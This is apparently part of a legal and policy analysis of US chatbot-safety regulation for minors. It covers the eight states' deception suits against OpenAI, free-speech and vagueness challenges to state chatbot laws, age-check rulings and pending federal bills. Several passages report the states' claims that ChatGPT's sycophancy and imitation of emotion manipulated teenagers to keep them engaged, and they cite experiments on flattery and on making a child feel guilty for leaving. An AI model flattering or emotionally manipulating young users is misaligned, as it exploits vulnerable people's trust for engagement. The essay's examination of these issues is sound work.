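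The October suits rest mainly on the allegation that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. The states cite the company's description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for the app, and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it broke. They also allege that whistleblowers and other insiders had warned of the dangers. They present ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

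The states had a practical reason to choose this approach. Every state has a general law against deceiving consumers, but none of the eight had a companion chatbot law in force, according to the comparison by Tobey and colleagues, and only three of them (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) had passed one.

Deception is also easier to prove than a defect that caused a death. A state generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead people, which it can do by comparing what a company told parents with what the company's own tests found. It does not have to prove what a particular teenager would have done if the chatbot had replied differently. Section 230 gives OpenAI little protection because the company wrote its own marketing, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. States have already used consumer-protection law to win $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States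 Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Suing over false advertising has weaknesses too. Courts often treat vague praise such as "trustworthy" as a boast that no sensible buyer takes literally, so the age ratings and any specific promises about safeguards may matter more. A company can also correct a false claim by withdrawing it, without changing the chatbot. The states suing OpenAI are therefore asking for more than honest advertising. They want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works and stronger protection for users, as well as civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models' values match human ones, which has little to do with how a chatbot treats teenagers.

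OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. The company conceded that no system can be perfect, promised further safeguards, and said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than for one company.

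The new protections may help OpenAI argue that courts do not need to order changes, but they do not rebut a legal claim about what the company told parents in earlier years. "Industry-leading" is a claim about safety that a state could test by running the same conversations on ChatGPT and its competitors.

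## Constitutional, federal and policy objections

The states' false-advertising claims against OpenAI are fairly safe from a free-speech defence, but laws on what a chatbot may say to a teenager are easier to attack. Nobody appears to have challenged a state chatbot law in court by early December 2026, so the litigation over social media is the best guide to how these laws would fare. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has brought much of it. In November it sued over New York's law on addictive feeds and over a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). Governor Hochul presented New York's chatbot law as building on the feeds law, so a ruling against the feeds law would give operators arguments against the chatbot law.

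### The free-speech argument in steps

A court first asks whether a law affects protected expression at all. Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out the test in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a case on the state's age-appropriate design code. Under that test, a law affects expression if it targets conduct with a "significant expressive element" or inevitably singles out people engaged in expression (Smith, 2026).

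The judge in Garcia's case left open whether a chatbot's replies are speech, although they look like it. *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, overstated the ruling by describing it as a rejection of free-speech rights for chatbots.

The litigation over California's social-media feed law suggests one way to decide whether a chatbot's operator is expressing something. The trial judge doubted that a feed is expressive if its algorithm responds only to how users behave. On appeal, Nelson (2025) held in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a separate case with the same name, that some feeds may be expressive and that the answer depends on the facts. By this reasoning, an operator that trains its chatbot to follow written guidelines on grief or politics has a good claim to be expressing something, but the claim is weaker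 if the model learned whatever kept people talking.

Courts must also decide whose speech a chatbot's output is. Software has no constitutional rights, so the speaker would have to be the operator or, on Character.AI, perhaps the user who wrote the character. Operators can avoid this question by relying on the rights of listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not decide whether the foreign senders had any.

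Children also have First Amendment rights. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and it gave little weight to the state's studies because they showed correlation, not causation. Much of the evidence on chatbots and loneliness is also correlational.

If the law restricts protected speech, whether courts uphold it depends largely on whether it is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of the topic or message. Calling the target a "feature" does not settle this. The feed law set defaults for minors' accounts that only a parent could change, including one that hid the number of likes on a post and one that made the account private. Nelson's panel held that the rule on likes was content-based but the privacy rule was not, because it applied regardless of what the child posted.

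A content-based rule must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The rule on likes failed this test. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The privacy rule met that standard.

States also have a procedural advantage when a trade group challenges a whole law before it takes effect. The challenger must identify everything the law covers and show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. NetChoice did not do this for the design code, so in March 2026 Smith's panel lifted the order blocking the code as a whole. A challenger to New York's chatbot law would have to consider homework tutors and shopping assistants as well as companions. A single operator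 could challenge the law only as it applies to its own product, but it might have to disclose to the state's lawyers how it trained that product.

In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026) finds the two California rulings encouraging. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the design code. The optimism is reasonable, but much of the states' success came from NetChoice's failure to build a sufficient record, and NetChoice can return with a better one.

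### A hotline, a notification and a compliment

A required hotline referral makes an operator say something it might not have chosen to say. The Supreme Court has restricted compelled speech since 1943, when it held that schools could not force children to salute the flag. NetChoice (2026) cites that case in its complaint against Minnesota's law requiring warnings on social media. It also notes that a federal court blocked a similar Colorado law in 2025, a decision now on appeal. On 13 November, NetChoice brought the same kind of challenge to warnings that New York had scripted (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

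A crisis-line referral is much easier to defend than these warnings. A warning label makes a company repeat a disputed claim that its own product is harmful, while a referral gives a phone number to someone who has just mentioned suicide. Courts are more willing to let states require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts. They developed that rule mainly for facts about a company's own goods and services, so it doesn't fit a crisis-line referral perfectly. But the burden is small, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* asks Congress to require "pause-and-direct" protocols for questions about self-harm. The referral requirement would very probably survive a legal challenge. SB 243 also requires a notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is closer to the warnings that NetChoice is fighting.

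**A ban on push notifications** to minors would apply whatever the notifications said, so it should face only intermediate scrutiny, and protecting children's sleep is an important interest. Even so, the trial judge blocked the feed law's restriction on notifying minors, and California did not appeal. In Arkansas, NetChoice has asked a court to block Act 900, which stops all notifications during hours the state chooses. Adam's Law is milder, because it only turns notifications off by default and lets a parent turn them on. A state would weaken its case if it stopped chatbots from sending notifications at night but let games and shops send them, since a court might doubt that sleep was the real reason.

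The most harmful notification is probably one in which a character tells a child that it misses her. A law that banned only such messages would still allow homework reminders, but it would invite strict scrutiny because it would regulate messages by their content. A legislature may therefore have to accept a broader rule than it would like so that it can defend the rule in court.

**A ban on stating opinions or flattering a minor**, like New York's, is the hardest of these rules to defend. The attorney general can find a violation only by judging what a reply says. If the reply is protected speech, New York would have to explain why a milder measure, such as a parent-controlled setting, would not be enough.

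The state can cite the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues to support restricting flattery, but the participants were not children and were not followed for long. There is hardly any evidence to support restricting chatbots' opinions, and a court could reasonably ask why a 16-year-old may read a critic's view of a film but not a chatbot's.

New York's best argument is that software has no opinions, so a chatbot that says it loved a film is misleading the child. That argument works well against chatbots that claim to be human or to have feelings, but hardly at all against praise of an essay. If a court treated the output as speech, it would probably strike down the ban on opinions, though the ban on flattery has a somewhat better chance of surviving. A rule against making a child feel guilty for leaving would be easier to defend than either, because it is narrower and experiments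 have tested the tactic directly. Courts can also strike down one part of a law and keep the rest, as Nelson's panel did with the rule on likes.

Adam's Law avoids an outright ban, but its risk-assessment requirement may be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit left in place an order blocking the design code's requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. Many of the risks that an operator must assess under Adam's Law also concern text that users read. California can argue that the code made companies judge other people's content, whereas Adam's Law makes them test their own product. No court has ruled on this distinction, though it is a good one.

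### Age checks after the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may keep such material from children and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. Techdirt's Masnick and Gellis, who oppose the ruling, warned that its effects would extend beyond pornography. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media.

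The Texas ruling strongly supports age checks before sexual role-play, such as Georgia's. It gives much less support to New York's age check before a chatbot may offer an opinion or recall a previous conversation, because children have a right to most speech that isn't sexual.

The Ninth Circuit has not settled whether California can require age checks. Smith's panel lifted the block on the design code's age-estimation requirement because NetChoice had not provided enough evidence. Nelson's panel found it too early to judge the feed law's age checks, which begin on 1 January 2027. Adam's Law applies the feed law's standard to users whose devices send no age signal, so a later ruling on the feed law's checks would also affect chatbots.

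### Vagueness

A law must be clear enough that people know what it forbids and officials can't decide case by case whom to punish. The design code prohibited using a child's data in a way that a business had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being (quoted in Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act*, 2026). Almost anything might harm some child's well-being, and a company cannot know in advance which child. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit kept this provision and the code's limits on manipulative interfaces blocked because both were probably too vague (Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta*, 2026).

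Six months earlier, the same court had rejected a vagueness challenge to an equally loose-sounding phrase, "addictive feed". The feed law defines the phrase by what the software does, which is select posts using information about the user or the user's device. An engineer can therefore check whether a feed qualifies without predicting how a child will feel.

By that standard, New York's twelve-hour limit on reusing confidences is clear, but its ban on flattery is vague. The Business Council, a New York business lobby, objected to an earlier text of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that an AI tutor could break the law by saying "I think you did a great job on that answer". The signed law still bans both opinions and flattery, so the example is still a good one. The Council's concern that the law would forbid "How can I help you today?" is less plausible.

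The best reply is that regulators can supply the missing detail. Courts have applied the word "reasonable" in negligence cases for well over a century, and Colorado's draft rules list the factors the state would look for in a company's testing and repairs. Tobey and colleagues note that many of these factors are already part of good corporate AI governance. New York's attorney general could likewise define flattery as a pattern that testers can measure. But Colorado's factors include no threshold for how many failures are too many, and a judge reviewing New York's law before any regulations exist would have only the statute to rely on.

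A law that bans designs because of their effects can also fail on free-speech grounds. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked Arkansas's Act 901, which barred social media platforms from using features they know can be harmful. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025), the judge found that the act prohibited too much protected speech. Connecticut's bar on chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms is similar but more precise, because it lists the harmful interactions. However, some of those interactions consist only of words.

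### What Congress has done

The House approved a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". One of the four Senate bills, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the committee unanimously, but the two chambers still have to settle their differences (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

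The GUARD Act is the strictest federal proposal on companion chatbots. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, summarises it as a ban on AI companions for minors, with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. Two other Senate bills, the SAFE KIDS Act and the CHATBOT Act, rely more on parents. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the first. Ambrose calls the second flawed but praises it for letting parents set limits.

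| Measure | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| House package | Combine several online safety measures for children | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |
| Kids Online Safety Act and three other Senate bills | Address addictive design and chatbots | Cleared committee, 5 August 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors | Cleared committee, 30 April 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Set national rules on chatbot safety, privacy and parental controls | Introduced, 23 June 2026 |
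| CHATBOT Act | Let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications | Introduced, April 2026 |

None of these measures is law, and any that Congress has not passed when its session ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Senators hope to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The provision they have added would let more victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms, but it would not set general rules for chatbots. In November, Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from using arbitration clauses in cases where a minor was harmed online. If the bill covers chatbots, it could matter a great deal to families, because a right to sue is much less useful when the terms of use send every dispute to a private arbitrator.

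### Whether federal law should override the states

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly doing so six months later. A presidential warning does not cancel state laws, but Congress can pre-empt them by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

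In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Meanwhile, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House was offering to support children's safety bills in exchange for pre-emption, and Senator Marsha Blackburn was leading the talks. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

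The most recent proposals leave states more room to regulate. Trahan has since revised the plan, and Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three major bills on advanced AI before Congress on 4 December would override stronger state laws. The state chatbot laws due to take effect on 1 January therefore remain in place.

Blackburn's office described its version as "subject-matter" pre-emption, which would stop states from regulating the topics in the federal package but no others. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that criticises the deal, reported that children's safety groups wanted to add the GUARD Act. This could hurt their cause, because states could no longer regulate chatbots once the package covered them, and laws such as Adam's Law could be pre-empted. The groups would do better to insist that any federal law set a minimum and leave states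 free to go further.

### Too strict, too varied or too weak

In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which he feared would amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors. The veto followed heavy lobbying over that bill and the milder SB 243. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the two bills as "dueling measures". Connecticut has since adopted a rule much like the one Newsom rejected, so his prediction will be tested in 2027. If general-purpose assistants stop serving teenagers there, his fear will have been justified.

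The Business Council makes a similar argument about New York, warning that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew their products. The concern is serious, but the law doesn't ban AI tutors, and one that explains fractions without flattery or personal opinions would remain legal. The council also wanted the state to see how its 2025 law worked before passing another. That law has no special rules for minors, so waiting would have taught legislators little about protecting children in particular.

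Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would raise costs without protecting children. The differences between New York's bans and California's assessments justify this worry. A national law would end the patchwork, but a weak one that overrode state laws would do so mainly by removing protections. Ambrose supports safeguards for children who express suicidal thoughts but opposes time limits and thinks legislators treat sycophancy as a scapegoat. The experimental evidence on sycophancy is stronger than that criticism suggests. Ambrose's objection to fixed time limits is more convincing, because such limits treat an hour of algebra the same as an hour of role-play.

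Some child-safety advocates oppose the bills because they consider them too weak. Slow Tech Revolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead* recounts an advocate's trip to testify against Colorado's HB 26-1263 alongside Juliana Peralta's mother, Cynthia Montoya. The advocate called the bill "worse than doing nothing". A weak law can do harm if legislators then consider the problem solved. But that judgment is hard to accept for Colorado's law, which requires age estimates and annual reports that operators would not otherwise have to produce.

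The advocates make a stronger case when they point to particular gaps. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports that the extra rules for children in an Arizona bill applied only to an "account holder who is a minor". These extra rules would therefore not protect a child who uses a free chatbot without registering.

### How companies shaped the bills

According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), the technology industry played a large part in drafting many of the state bills. Some that became law in 2026 contain wording that will exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Several states largely copied California's SB 243, which consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. The criticism about exemptions applies less to New York's S9051B, which clearly covers general-purpose assistants, and to Adam's Law, which probably does.

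Google's federal proposals include self-harm protocols, disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, and a ban on game-like rewards. These rules are sensible and mostly easy to defend in court, but none would limit what a chatbot remembers about a child or how warmly it talks to her. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected even to the wording on minors in Hawaii's bill, which advocates thought too lenient.

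OpenAI supported SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, after joining Common Sense Media in an earlier ballot proposal. A large company can gain from a law whose audits and assessments cost its smaller rivals proportionately more, and it may prefer rules it helped write to a jury's verdict. These incentives give legislators a reason to read OpenAI's suggestions closely, but they don't show that the law is weak. Adam's Law will make OpenAI limit children to two hours a day unless a parent decides otherwise, and it leaves families free to sue.
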